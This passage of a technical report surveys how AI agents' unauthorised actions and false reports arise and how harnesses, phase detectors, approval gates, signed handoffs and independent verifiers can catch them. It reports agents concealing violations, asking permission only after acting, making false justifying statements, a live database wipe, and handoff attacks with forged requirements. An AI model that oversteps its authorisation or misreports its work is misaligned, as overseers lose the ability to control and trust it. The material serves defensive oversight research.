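The most worrying false reports hide something the agent was not allowed to do. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, its head of safety systems cited problems with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it communicated back to the user. Fayyazi and colleagues studied both problems together in four open-weight models.

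The experiment used 24 types of task, each in two versions that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. That fact determined whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action, such as granting someone access. The tools were simulated, and a log recorded what the agent did. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the log.

The share of runs with a concealed violation is the product of two rates:

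$$\Pr(\text{violation and false report}) = \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \Pr(\text{false report} \mid \text{violation})$$

| Model | Violated after reading the deciding fact | False reports after a violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | 0.9% |

Gemma-4 broke the rules most often but usually admitted it. Muse broke them less than a quarter as often but concealed about three times as many violations. A company that compared only violation rates would choose Muse over Gemma-4 without learning that Muse concealed more violations.

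Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as though they had not acted. When the approver refused, they reported that they had been unable to proceed. Among 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% otherwise.

Part of that gap comes from differences between the models. Muse asked afterwards in 43% of its violations, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it had asked or not. Among violations by the same model on the same type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as common after a late request, down from nearly nine times. A late request is a useful warning sign for some models, but its absence does not show that a report is true.

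When the researchers gave the agent the true activity log before it wrote its report, the share of false reports in the late-request cases fell only from 80% to 71%. The person reading the report should therefore get the log directly.

Preventing the violation worked better than trying to correct the report. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict unauthorised actions before they ran. Intervening when the classifier flagged an action reduced the share of cases with a misreported violation from 10% to 1% across three models. The method requires access to a model's internals, and the models in the study were fairly small, with 20 to 30 billion parameters.

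Agents can also make false statements before they act. Of 894 recorded changes that older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made to customers' bookings and accounts, 227 broke policy. In 26% of these violations, the agent first made a false statement that seemed to justify the change. It never did so before a permitted change. Checking only the final report would come too late to prevent these violations.

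### What users notice

Users often have little besides the final report from which to learn what an agent did. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, the agent misstated what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read descriptions of five failures and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The failures they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Participants rated a failure as harder to notice if they had never experienced it.

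Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. They judged written scenarios, so the survey measures how noticeable people think failures are, not how often they miss real ones. People would also be unable to report experiencing failures they hadn't noticed, which would lower the reported numbers. Still, it would be unwise to mention a serious problem only near the end of a long report.

### Requirements for wrapping up

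The agent should delete only what a record shows it created. The harness should make this record as the agent works, with an identifier for every file, server and login the agent creates. Before deleting anything, the agent should check that nobody else has started using it, since another user's data may now be in the agent's scratch table. When the agent deletes a link, it should remove only the link and never its target.

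Owain.Codes rebuilt the clean-up script to tag each database copy with the project that owns it, delete only copies that belong to the current project, and leave anything it can't identify. A dry run lists the planned deletions without carrying them out. If the list of active working folders comes back empty, the script deletes nothing, which is sensible because the query may have failed.

If an agent edits the script inside a session's working folder, the new version runs the next time that session starts, possibly before anyone has reviewed it. The agent in the mirror deletion also ran a script it had just written. A person or a separate check should approve new clean-up code before it runs on anything that matters.

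The harness should revoke temporary access, and every login should also have an expiry time. A rule that removes access when a session ends properly can fail if the program crashes or, as with the archived chats, if the user ends the session in an unexpected way. The login still expires in these cases.

The next requirement is to compare the end state with the start. Let $S_0$ be the set of items at the start, $D$ the approved deletions and $K$ the new items that somebody wants to keep. The expected end state is

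$$E = (S_0 \setminus D) \cup K$$

If $S_1$ is the actual end state, then $E \setminus S_1$ contains whatever is missing and $S_1 \setminus E$ contains whatever is left over. In the mirror deletion, the missing set would have included the 48,218 live files. The comparison has to cover file contents as well as names, because after that deletion Git could still list thousands of files whose data was gone. It will also show changes made by other people, which the agent should report and not undo. Something other than the agent should make the comparison, as a later section explains.

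For the staging task, the clean-up could look like this:

| Item | What the record shows | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Folder of query results | The agent created it, and nobody else has used it | The agent deletes it |
| Spare server used to test the backup | The agent started it, and it costs $12 a day | The agent shuts it down |
| Backup of the old database | The agent created it, but the administrator wants to keep it until 31 January | It stays, and the clean-up login can't reach it |
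| An export file in the same folder | Nothing shows who created it | It stays, and the agent lists it in the report |
| Deletion login | The harness issued it for this task | The harness revokes it and confirms that it no longer works |
| Logs of the inspection and deletion | They are evidence of what the agent did | They stay, out of the agent's reach |

The export file shows why the record matters. It sits among the agent's own files and looks like a leftover, but it might be another team's only copy.

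The final report should put deviations first, followed by unfinished work and anything still running. Successes can come last, because the administrator needs to do least about them. An invented report might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Deviations | The second agent changed a comment in one configuration file, which was outside its instructions. It restored the original text, and a comparison shows no remaining difference. |
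| Unfinished | The billing program's file still contains the old address. The billing team has to confirm the new one. |
| Still there | The backup, at $4 a month until 31 January, and one export file of unknown origin. |
| Completed | The old database is gone, and every other configuration file is free of its address. The deletion log and the comparison are attached. |

If there are no deviations, the first row should read "none found" and include the check that was done, because a blank row could mean that nobody looked.

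## How a change of phase can be detected

Most of the rules for the staging task change when the agent moves to a new phase. For example, the deletion login should work only while the agent is executing an approved deletion. A harness that applies such rules automatically must detect the agent's current phase. Several research groups have inferred the phase from agents' actions, mostly to study how coding agents solve problems rather than to control them.

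### Looking up the tool

The simplest method is a fixed table that maps each tool's name to a phase label, such as "exploring" for a file search or "executing" for an edit. The harness can look up the label before the tool call runs, so it can still block the call.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, used a more detailed version on 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. They used text patterns to match each action together with its response and assign the pair one of 13 symbols. For example, a clean edit gets a different symbol from an edit that causes a syntax error. The labels are more informative as a result, but the complete label exists only after the action has run.

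A lookup that gives each tool one label works badly for general-purpose tools such as the terminal. When Sahoo and colleagues considered giving all terminal commands the same label, 70–80% of the states in their reference graphs fell into one category.

### Rules that use context

Other methods also consider the content of the command and what the agent did earlier. An agent may make the same tool call, such as opening the test file `test_api.py`, for different reasons. It is probably trying to understand the program if it has not edited anything yet, and probably checking its work if it has just changed the program.

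Sahoo and colleagues apply seven rules in order. The first four give fixed labels to searches, checks, edits and bookkeeping. The other three consider whether the agent has already edited any source code, whether the target is a test file, and whether the agent changed that file earlier. Liu and colleagues first check whether an action can belong to only one phase, then use similar context. The methods label the same read differently:

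| Method | Before an edit | After an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Exploring | Exploring |
| Sahoo and colleagues, with a file-reading tool | Exploration | Verification |
| Sahoo and colleagues, with the terminal command `cat` | Exploration | Exploration |
| Liu and colleagues, with `cat` | Localization | Validation |

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to assign each step one of six phases, based on the step's main event. The researchers applied these rules to 2,500 runs by Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. A language model can add finer labels, but the researchers keep these out of their main results because a different model might label the same step differently.

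Sahoo and colleagues compared their rule-based labels with those of five software engineers and two language models. The seven raters labelled 200 steps and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.933. The rules matched the consensus on 93.8% of the 192 steps that had one, which means about 12 errors. With a sample of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 96%. The comparison left out the eight steps without a consensus, which were probably the hardest, and all the runs came from one harness.

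Most of the errors involved file reads after an edit. These errors matter little for safety, because reading a file changes nothing whether the agent is exploring or verifying. Labelling a destructive command as a read would be more serious. The terminal command `find` usually searches for files, but it has an option that deletes whatever it finds. Both groups' published rules would treat the command as a search even with that option. Liu and colleagues do recognise a similar case, in which `cat` writes to a file instead of displaying it.

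The phases in these studies also differ from the four used here. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's file look alike, so telling clean-up apart from execution requires a record of what the agent created. A handoff is easier to detect when it has its own tool call. For instance, Shu and colleagues record the launch of another agent as a separate type of action.

### State machines learned from traces

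A program can also learn the usual order of actions from recorded runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message in a run to a short activity name, such as "search" or "edit". The program arranges the runs in a tree, then merges all the points that follow the same activity. The result is a state machine, a map of which activity can follow which. On twelve datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build.

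The machine can then estimate how unusual the next activity is. Let $C(q,a)$ be the number of times activity $a$ followed state $q$ in the recorded runs, and $|A|$ the number of activity types. The estimated probability is

$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + |A|}$$

Suppose there are 20 activity types and the recorded agents did something after a search 100 times. They read a file 49 times and never deleted anything. Adding one to the count for each type gives an estimated probability of 50/120, or 42%, for a read and 1/120, or 0.8%, for a deletion. A harness could pause at any activity with a probability below 1%.

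Cho and colleagues used such estimates to predict which runs would fail. Their best AUROC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. A live version also ranked failing runs above successful ones before the runs finished. But these scores measure how well the machine predicts failure, not whether it identifies the phase. The machine puts searches before and after an edit into the same state, so it can't distinguish the two reads of `test_api.py`.

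The machine also learns which sequences are common, and these may not be safe. If agents usually delete databases without testing the backup, that sequence will look normal. SafetyDrift also learns from transitions, but it tracks levels of risk instead of activities.

### Boundaries the agent declares

The agent can also announce each new phase. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, told coding agents to state each new explanation of a bug when they adopted it. Each statement began a phase that lasted until the next statement or the end of the run. The statements averaged 52 tokens and made up 9.8% of what the agents wrote.

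To test whether these boundaries reflected the agents' behaviour, Wei removed the statements and had an annotator place the boundaries. The annotator matched 24 of 40, while random placement would match about 11.5. A mechanical rule based on test runs did no better than chance. The statements therefore contain real information that is hard to recover afterwards, although 40 boundaries is a small sample.

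Wei's phases follow the agent's ideas, not its effects on the world. An agent could read a file, edit it and delete another in a single phase, as long as it was pursuing one explanation. A company could ask the agent to declare its effects instead, but the harness would still have to rely on the agent to recognise and report them.

The methods differ in when they work and in what kind of evidence supports them:

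| Method | When it works | Comparison with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção's patterns | Once the response arrives | Researchers wrote the patterns |
| Sahoo and colleagues' rules | Tested on finished runs, but they use only earlier steps | Seven annotators, five of them human, labelled 200 steps |
| Liu and colleagues' rules | Live, adding under 10 milliseconds | Two authors and GPT-5 agreed on the table of actions |
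| Shu and colleagues' rules | Built for finished runs | Researchers wrote the rules |
| Cho and colleagues' state machine | Live, after learning from earlier runs | Tested against task outcomes |
| Wei's declarations | Live, if the instruction is there from the start | An annotator matched 24 of 40 boundaries |

Liu and colleagues' live system also warned agents about problems such as repeated failed edits, and sometimes undid recent steps. It removed the problems in 94.1% of 86 cases where they had persisted. A harness can therefore analyse phases quickly enough to intervene, but the result measures wasted effort rather than safety.

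### Contact and force in robotics

Robots can also use contact forces as evidence of a phase change. *FACTR 2* (2026) estimates the external force on a robot arm's joints, even on arms that have no force sensor. The estimate stays near zero while the arm moves freely and rises clearly on contact. The system uses it to divide recordings into free motion, pre-contact and contact.

FACTR 2 uses hysteresis to keep the label from switching back and forth, so a phase starts at one threshold and ends at another. For example, the contact phase might begin when the reading rises above 2 units and end only when it falls below 1. A reading that varies between 1.4 and 1.6 would then leave the label unchanged, whereas a single threshold at 1.5 would keep switching it.

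*FR-VLA* (2026) similarly keeps the contact label through jams, retractions and brief gaps in the force. It labels the moments just before contact as "approach", which it can do only after the contact has happened. This works for preparing training data, but a robot that needs to slow down before touching something must detect the approach before contact.

A live detector has to balance false alarms against missed contacts. *CoPRE* (2026) reports contact only after several readings in a row reach the threshold. Requiring more readings prevents more false alarms, but the detector may then miss a light or brief touch.

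A robot can sometimes get better evidence by moving. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), a robot has to tell whether a person is holding an object firmly or only touching it. The two can look the same if the robot moves the object only downwards, but when it makes small movements both up and down, only a firm grasp resists in both directions. Checking the identifier just before deleting the staging database is a similar test in software.

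### Recognising the phases of an operation

Detecting the phases of a surgery is the closest match to detecting phases in a long agentic task. The Cholec80 dataset contains 80 videos of gallbladder removal, an operation divided into seven phases, such as preparation, dissection and cleaning. *SurgicalMamba* (Oh and Sun, 2026) labels the phase at each moment using only the video so far. Its labels were right 94.6% of the time, or 96.1% when errors within 10 seconds of a phase boundary were scored more leniently.

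The lenient score, which allows a 10-second margin on each side of a phase boundary, removes more than a quarter of the errors. If an operation lasts 30 to 90 minutes and has six boundaries, these margins cover about 2–7% of it, so errors are several times as common near a boundary as elsewhere. Accuracy also depends on the operation and was 89.5% on AutoLaparo, a collection of hysterectomy videos.

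An overall score can also hide poor results on short phases. *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on Cholec80, but two long dissection phases account for 77% of the test samples. The weakest phase, cleaning and coagulation, had an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of true cases the system finds. The paper links the weaker scores to some phases being rare and neighbouring phases looking similar.

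Guo, Valdastri and Sarikaya (2026), in *TTDF*, tested the detection of the transitions themselves. A detection counted only if it had the right phases before and after, and came close enough to the true time. They started with every change in a recogniser's label, then added three filters:

| Filters in use | Precision | Recall | False detections per true transition | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
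| None | 9.3% | 67.2% | 6.57 | 0 s |
| New label must last 5 seconds | 20.9% | 64.3% | 2.43 | 5.0 s |
| Order must also occur in the training videos | 32.1% | 64.3% | 1.36 | 5.0 s |
| A trained model must also confirm the change | 47.0% | 53.1% | 0.60 | 6.3 s |

Without filters, more than nine in ten detected transitions were wrong. Isolated errors barely affect moment-by-moment accuracy, but each can create two false transitions, one into the wrong phase and one out of it. The recogniser was a variant of a 2020 design, so a newer one might do better.

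The filters removed most of the false detections, but they also lost some real transitions and added a delay. Applying them to every transition would be dangerous with a software agent. If the harness waited for five executing steps before it tightened the checks, the agent could already have deleted the database. The rule about order would also help less, because agents return to earlier phases far more freely than surgeons do.

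### Why detection fails

Even a good labeller has trouble when one step contains several actions. An agent can join commands so that a single call searches a folder, copies a file and deletes another. A method that labels the whole step by its main action could describe ten reads and one deletion as exploration. Liu and colleagues split such calls into their parts before labelling them.

Phases can also overlap. If the main agent reads documentation while a subagent updates a database, no single phase label is right for the whole task. The harness should label each agent separately and base any shared limits on the riskiest phase any agent is in.

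An agent may mislabel its current phase because it has misunderstood a command, is trying to avoid a check, or has followed an instruction planted in a web page. A declaration such as "I am about to delete the database" is still a useful warning. But "I am only inspecting" should not remove a safeguard, because the safeguard exists for cases where that statement is false.

Finally, the agent may misread its environment. This happened in July 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of the database behind a personal website. In a Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer wrote that they had tried Claude Code and that it wiped their entire database within ten minutes.

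Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can replay earlier changes on a disposable copy called a "shadow database". The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database.

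Prisma cleared the production database and began rebuilding it from outdated files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old files did not include them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then admitted what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

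A table of tool names would probably have labelled the command as exploration, since it is meant for comparing. The agent's earlier actions would not have helped much either, because the same command is harmless when the address belongs to a disposable database. The harness needed information about what was at that address.

Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of Prisma's developer, that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. He argues that such data losses are failures of the tool more than of the agent. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, and it refuses to apply a set of changes if the database is not at the version they were written for. That check doesn't show whether the database is live, so a company would also need to store a marker such as "production" in the database and have the harness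 read it.

### What a 95% accurate detector misses

Suppose an agent performs a 200-step task that includes 10 commit steps. A detector has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the commit steps, and 95% specificity, so it correctly ignores 95% of the others. The expected numbers of errors per task are

$$\text{misses} = 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 190 \times 0.05 = 9.5$$

Over 100 tasks, the detector misses 50 commit steps. If its errors are independent, about 40% of tasks contain at least one miss, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Half of its 19 alarms per task are false, which could add to approval fatigue. To miss only one commit step in 100 tasks, the detector would need a sensitivity of 99.9%.

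### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

The two kinds of error have very different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the next step would do serious damage, $D$ the cost of that damage and $a$ the cost of a check that would prevent it. The check is worthwhile if

$$pD > a$$

If a check costs \$1 of somebody's time and the damage would cost \$10,000, the check is worthwhile whenever $p$, the probability that the step is unsafe, is above 0.01%. A single warning sign can easily raise $p$ above that threshold. Dropping the check is justified only if the probability that the step is safe is above 99.99%, and a 95% accurate detector can't establish that by itself.

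This leads to a rule with three parts. The harness tightens its checks at the first sign of a riskier phase, loosens them only on confirmed evidence, and guards irreversible actions whatever the phase label. For the staging agent, it might treat different signals like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The detector labels one step as executing | Tighten |
| The agent says that it is about to delete something | Tighten |
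| The agent runs a command that the harness doesn't recognise | Tighten |
| The agent says that it has gone back to inspecting | No change |
| Five steps in a row raise no alarm, and the database's own log shows no change in progress | Loosen |
| The agent tries to delete the database in any phase | Ask the administrator |

The following example compares this rule with one based only on phase. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that the log check is always correct. The 200 steps consist of 160 reads, 30 reversible changes and 10 consecutive commit steps. While the checks are tight, the agent has a read-only login and must ask before it can change anything. The checks stay tight until five steps in a row pass without an alarm. The guard on irreversible actions catches 98% of commit steps and wrongly stops 1% of reversible changes.

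| Rule | Commit steps missed in 100 tasks | Approval requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Phase only: ask at every alarm | 50 | 19.0 |
| Phase only: ask if a flagged step tries to change something | 50 | 11.0 |
| Guard irreversible actions and ignore phase | 20 | 10.1 |
| Ask about flagged changes, and guard irreversible actions | 1–20 | 11.8 |
| Tighten quickly and loosen slowly, without the guard | 4 | 18.5 |
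| Tighten quickly, loosen slowly, and guard irreversible actions | 0.1–4 | 18.7 |

Where a range is given, the lower figure applies if the detector and the guard make unrelated mistakes, and the higher figure applies if they fail on the same steps as often as possible. The full rule misses far fewer commit steps than asking at every alarm, with about as many requests. It can keep the checks tight for longer because the agent can still read without asking.

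Keeping the checks tight helps because one alarm protects the steps that follow. The first commit step gets through only if the detector misses it and has raised no alarm in the previous five steps, which has a probability of

$$0.05 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.039$$

The other nine steps together add only about 0.002, giving roughly 4 misses in 100 tasks. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. If it misses one commit step because it mistakes a production system for a test system, it will probably miss the next nine for the same reason. If it always missed either all ten or none, the rule without the guard would miss about 46 steps in 100 tasks instead of 4.

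With these numbers, the guard alone also produces fewer misses and fewer requests than either phase-only rule. A company that can build only one of the two should probably start with the guard. Phase detection is more useful as a second layer, for commit steps that the guard fails to recognise.

The guard works best in the system that carries out the action, which can detect the effect directly. Prisma 8, for example, marks each planned change as destructive or not. When no one is present to answer, its update command refuses changes that would destroy data unless the caller has accepted them in advance. Madden admits that this cannot stop an agent that has the database's password and connects without going through Prisma.

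The guard can't rely on the wording of commands, since the command in the July deletion contained neither "drop" nor "delete". The first commit step did all the damage, so tightening the checks afterwards would have been too late. A production login without permission to drop tables or delete their contents would have stopped it, even with the step labelled as exploration.

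## How overseers can verify a change of phase

A detector has to infer the phase from what the agent does. At the few transitions that lead towards a commit point, the harness can avoid the need for inference by making the agent ask before it moves on. The staging agent can't delete anything without a deletion login, so issuing that login marks a clear boundary, however the agent describes its progress. The overseer (the person or program that supervises the agent) then has to verify a request instead of guessing whether the phase has changed.

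### Three claims to check

A request to move on rests on three claims: that the previous phase is finished, that somebody has authorised the next one, and that the permissions now in force match it. Before the deletion, the evidence might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can supply it without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier work is finished | A restored copy with the right contents, and a week of logs without a connection attempt | The backup system and the database |
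| The deletion is authorised | An approval that names the database's identifier and the previewed effects | The approval system, where the administrator logs in |
| The permissions match | A list of what the login can do, and a failed attempt to open the backup with it | The hosting company's permission system |

Evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for another. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from information that can change what it is permitted to do. A connection log can show that nobody uses the database, but it can't authorise the deletion. A line in a configuration file that reads "deletion approved" can't authorise it either, since anyone with access to the file could have written it. And the administrator's approval doesn't show that the database is unused.

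The match between approval and permissions can fail without anyone noticing. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service will accept a message to Bob, and its own check will have worked correctly. The harness should therefore confirm that

$$\text{effects the login allows} \subseteq \text{effects the user approved}$$

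A login that can manage every database in the company fails this test, even if the agent deletes only the right one.

Some conditions also can't be checked at the time of approval. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a service robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. Software can check the plan against the hospital's policies in advance, but only later information shows that a clinical procedure has closed one of the rooms. They conclude that agents need at least three separate layers of checks. That number depends on how they divide up safety, and they report no experiment, but the point about timing also applies to software agents. This is why the connection log is checked again just before the deletion.

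### How a gate works

A gate could handle each request in six steps:

1. The agent submits a form that names the transition, the target's identifier and the exact operation. It can add an explanation for the log, but the gate ignores it.
2. The harness collects the evidence itself from the database, the backup system and the approval record.
3. The harness compares the evidence with conditions that somebody wrote before the task began.
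4. If every condition holds, the harness withdraws the old permissions and issues new ones that cover only the approved work and soon expire.
5. Just before a protected operation runs, the harness checks that nothing relevant has changed.
6. The harness logs the request, the evidence and the decision in a place the agent can't edit. It logs refusals as well.

In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a system that works in much this way. It can allow a request, deny it, report that it can't decide, or require a new authorisation because something has changed. A request proceeds only if the system allows it, so missing evidence never counts as permission.

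In one system, each permission can be used only once, for one exact operation. A change in the policy or the relevant state cancels it. Each request also has its own identifier, so if the agent repeats a request, the system returns the record of the first attempt instead of acting twice.

That protection is incomplete. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, so its next attempt may use different inputs or a different tool. The harness would then treat that attempt as a new request, although the first one may already have succeeded. The harness should check the outcome of the first request with the outside service before it allows another attempt.

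For the staging task, the full set of gates might look like this. "Switching off" and "deleting" are both parts of the execution phase.

| Transition | What the harness checks | Permissions it issues | When they end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to exploring | The administrator's request identifies one database | Read its structure, its logs and the configuration files | After a day |
| Exploring to switching off | Someone has resolved or accepted every open item, and the administrator has approved the switch-off | Block connections, copy the database, restore the copy on a spare server | After four hours |
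| Switching off to deleting | The restored copy matches, a week has passed without a connection attempt, and the administrator has approved the preview | Delete the database with this identifier | After one use or 15 minutes |
| Deleting to handing off | The hosting company no longer lists the database, and the deletion login no longer works | The second agent may remove the old address from every listed file except billing's | On Friday |
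| Handing off to wrapping up | The second agent has returned the constraint and the blocker correctly, and only billing's file still contains the address | Delete items that the record shows the first agent created | After an hour |
| Wrapping up to finished | The end state matches the expected one, and every login issued for the task fails | None | |
| Any phase to exploring | No operation is still running | Read only | After a day |

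Only the switch-off and the deletion need a new decision from a person. Going back to exploring needs no approval because it only takes access away, and an approval step might discourage an agent from stopping when it finds a problem.

### Permitted steps in a forbidden order

A gate that checks each operation against a list of allowed ones can still miss a dangerous sequence. Zhu and Wang show this with an agent that is diagnosing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send customers' traffic to the selected version. Customers must never reach a version that nobody has reviewed. The paper compares two traces:

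| Step | Safe trace | Unsafe trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the unreviewed version | Select the unreviewed version |
| 2 | Record a review | Send customers' traffic to it |
| 3 | Send customers' traffic to it | |

Every step in both traces is on the allowed list. A checker with no memory receives the same request to send traffic in both cases, so it must either allow both requests, which permits the unsafe trace, or block both, which stops the safe one.

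The agent can reach the unsafe trace by changing its own goal. After selecting the version, it might adopt the subgoal "production responds", which is easier to achieve and leaves out the review. Zhu and Wang's system checks a new subgoal when the agent proposes it, before the agent can act on it. The central condition is

$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap t^{-1}L$$

Here $K_{\text{new}}$ is the set of action sequences that the new subgoal could lead to, and $K_{\text{parent}}$ is the set that the larger goal still allows. $L$ is the set the user approved, $t$ is what the agent has done so far, and $t^{-1}L$ is the set of sequences that may still follow $t$. Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, $t^{-1}L$ contains "review, then send traffic" but not "send traffic" on its own, so the system rejects the subgoal.

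Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 pairs of cases. One case in each pair is harmless and the other departs from the approved task. Every method in the table completed all 48 harmless cases.

| Check | Departures stopped in time | Departures that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed operations | 4 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Check of the whole sequence | 37 | 0 |
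| Full system | 48 | 0 |

Checking the whole sequence prevented every forbidden state, but it let through 11 departures that broke other rules. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined subtasks without the required evidence.

The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly, not that it would catch every departure by a real agent. The researchers wrote both versions of each case, and no language model proposed the subgoals. The 48 pairs also contain only 25 distinct structures.

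The paper's safety proof depends on eight assumptions, some of which are hard to meet in practice. Every protected effect must pass through the gate, so the proof does not cover an agent with a second route to the database. The operation that runs must be the one the gate checked, and the model of its effects must be accurate. The Prisma command that wiped a live database in July would have broken the accuracy assumption if the gate had modelled it as a harmless comparison. Nothing relevant may change between the last check and the action, and all the work must fall under one user's approved task. Someone must also write that task in a formal vocabulary, because the system does not interpret ordinary language.

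The method requires much more computation when subtasks run in parallel, because the system has to check every possible order of their steps. Two subtasks of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three can interleave in 756,756. The test system does not return a decision when the number exceeds 4,096.

### What a signature shows

The gate before wrapping up relies on messages between two agents, so the harness must verify that nobody altered them. It can do this with digital signatures. The sender's software uses a private key to compute a code from the message's text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the text. If somebody changes even one character, the check fails.

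A valid signature shows which key signed the text and that the text is unchanged, but not that it was complete or correct. If the first agent's handoff leaves out the administrator's instruction not to restart anything, the signature will still be valid, and the second agent may restart a server.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the gap on synthetic office tasks. One agent read a request and listed its mandatory requirements, each as an exact quotation with a rule that code could check. Ordinary code signed the list. Other agents then produced a decision, and code compared it with the list. If the decision broke a rule, the agents had one chance to repair it, and the system refused to act if the repair failed.

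The table gives the percentage of runs in which the system acted on a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements. The structured handoff had fixed fields but no signature and no final check.

| Situation | Handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Structured | 56.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| No attack | Signed list | 14.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| Requirement altered in transit | Structured | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
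| Requirement altered in transit | Unsigned list | 79.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 |
| Requirement altered in transit | Signed list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False line added before signing | Signed list | 37.5 | 63.9 | 97.2 |

The zeros follow from how signatures work. The unsigned list gave much less protection because the code compared the decision with the forged rule. But with Qwen, the signed system refused to act in 97.9% of the runs with an altered requirement and completed none of them correctly. Across this attack and two others that targeted the later agents, signing and checking cut Qwen's rate of unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%.

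Signing didn't help when the attacker added a false line before the code signed the list. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the agent to leave it out. Every unsafe decision in these attacks came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. Even without an attack, the signed list did slightly worse than the structured handoff for the two models that already rarely broke requirements, because the code enforced requirements that the agent had extracted wrongly. When the researchers gave Qwen's system a correct list, it made no unsafe decisions.

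Chen and colleagues then designed a gate that checks the list before the code signs it. For example, it looks for sentences that contain words such as "must" or "never" but that the list does not cover. When they replayed the recorded runs with the gate, it stopped every unsafe decision that the false line had caused. It also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen, 11.1% with gpt-oss and 22.2% with gemma.

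Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen, only 4 would have succeeded; 7 would have led to an unsafe decision, and 11 would have failed or ended in a refusal anyway. The attacks used three fixed wordings, and the gate's word list came partly from them, so a differently worded attack might get through. For important handoffs, the researchers recommend that the administrator read the extracted list before the software signs it, but they have not tested this.

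### Checking the end state independently

An overseer also needs to know whether the work is finished without relying on the agent's own report. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones. After the agent stops, a second agent inspects the device, turns the instruction into a list of requirements and gathers evidence for each. The verifier can use the first agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement has been met. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

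The verifier must not change what it is checking. The harness accepts only a fixed list of read-only commands and rejects inputs that could run other commands. It also compares fingerprints of the stored data taken before and after the inspection.

The Android harness also records the starting state, because many requirements concern a change from it. In one case the agent had to record one video but recorded three. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store, while two simpler methods accepted the run.

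The table compares VeriCUA with a model that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. In the table, an abstention counts as a verdict of failure.

| Test environment | Screenshot judge: accuracy | VeriCUA: accuracy | Screenshot judge: failures accepted | VeriCUA: failures accepted | VeriCUA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
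| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false claims of completion. How far an overseer can trust its acceptances also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On OSWorld, where agents succeeded at 44.3% of tasks, the official checker confirmed 80.3% of VeriCUA's acceptances. If an agent succeeded at 95% of tasks and VeriCUA's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of VeriCUA's acceptances would be right.

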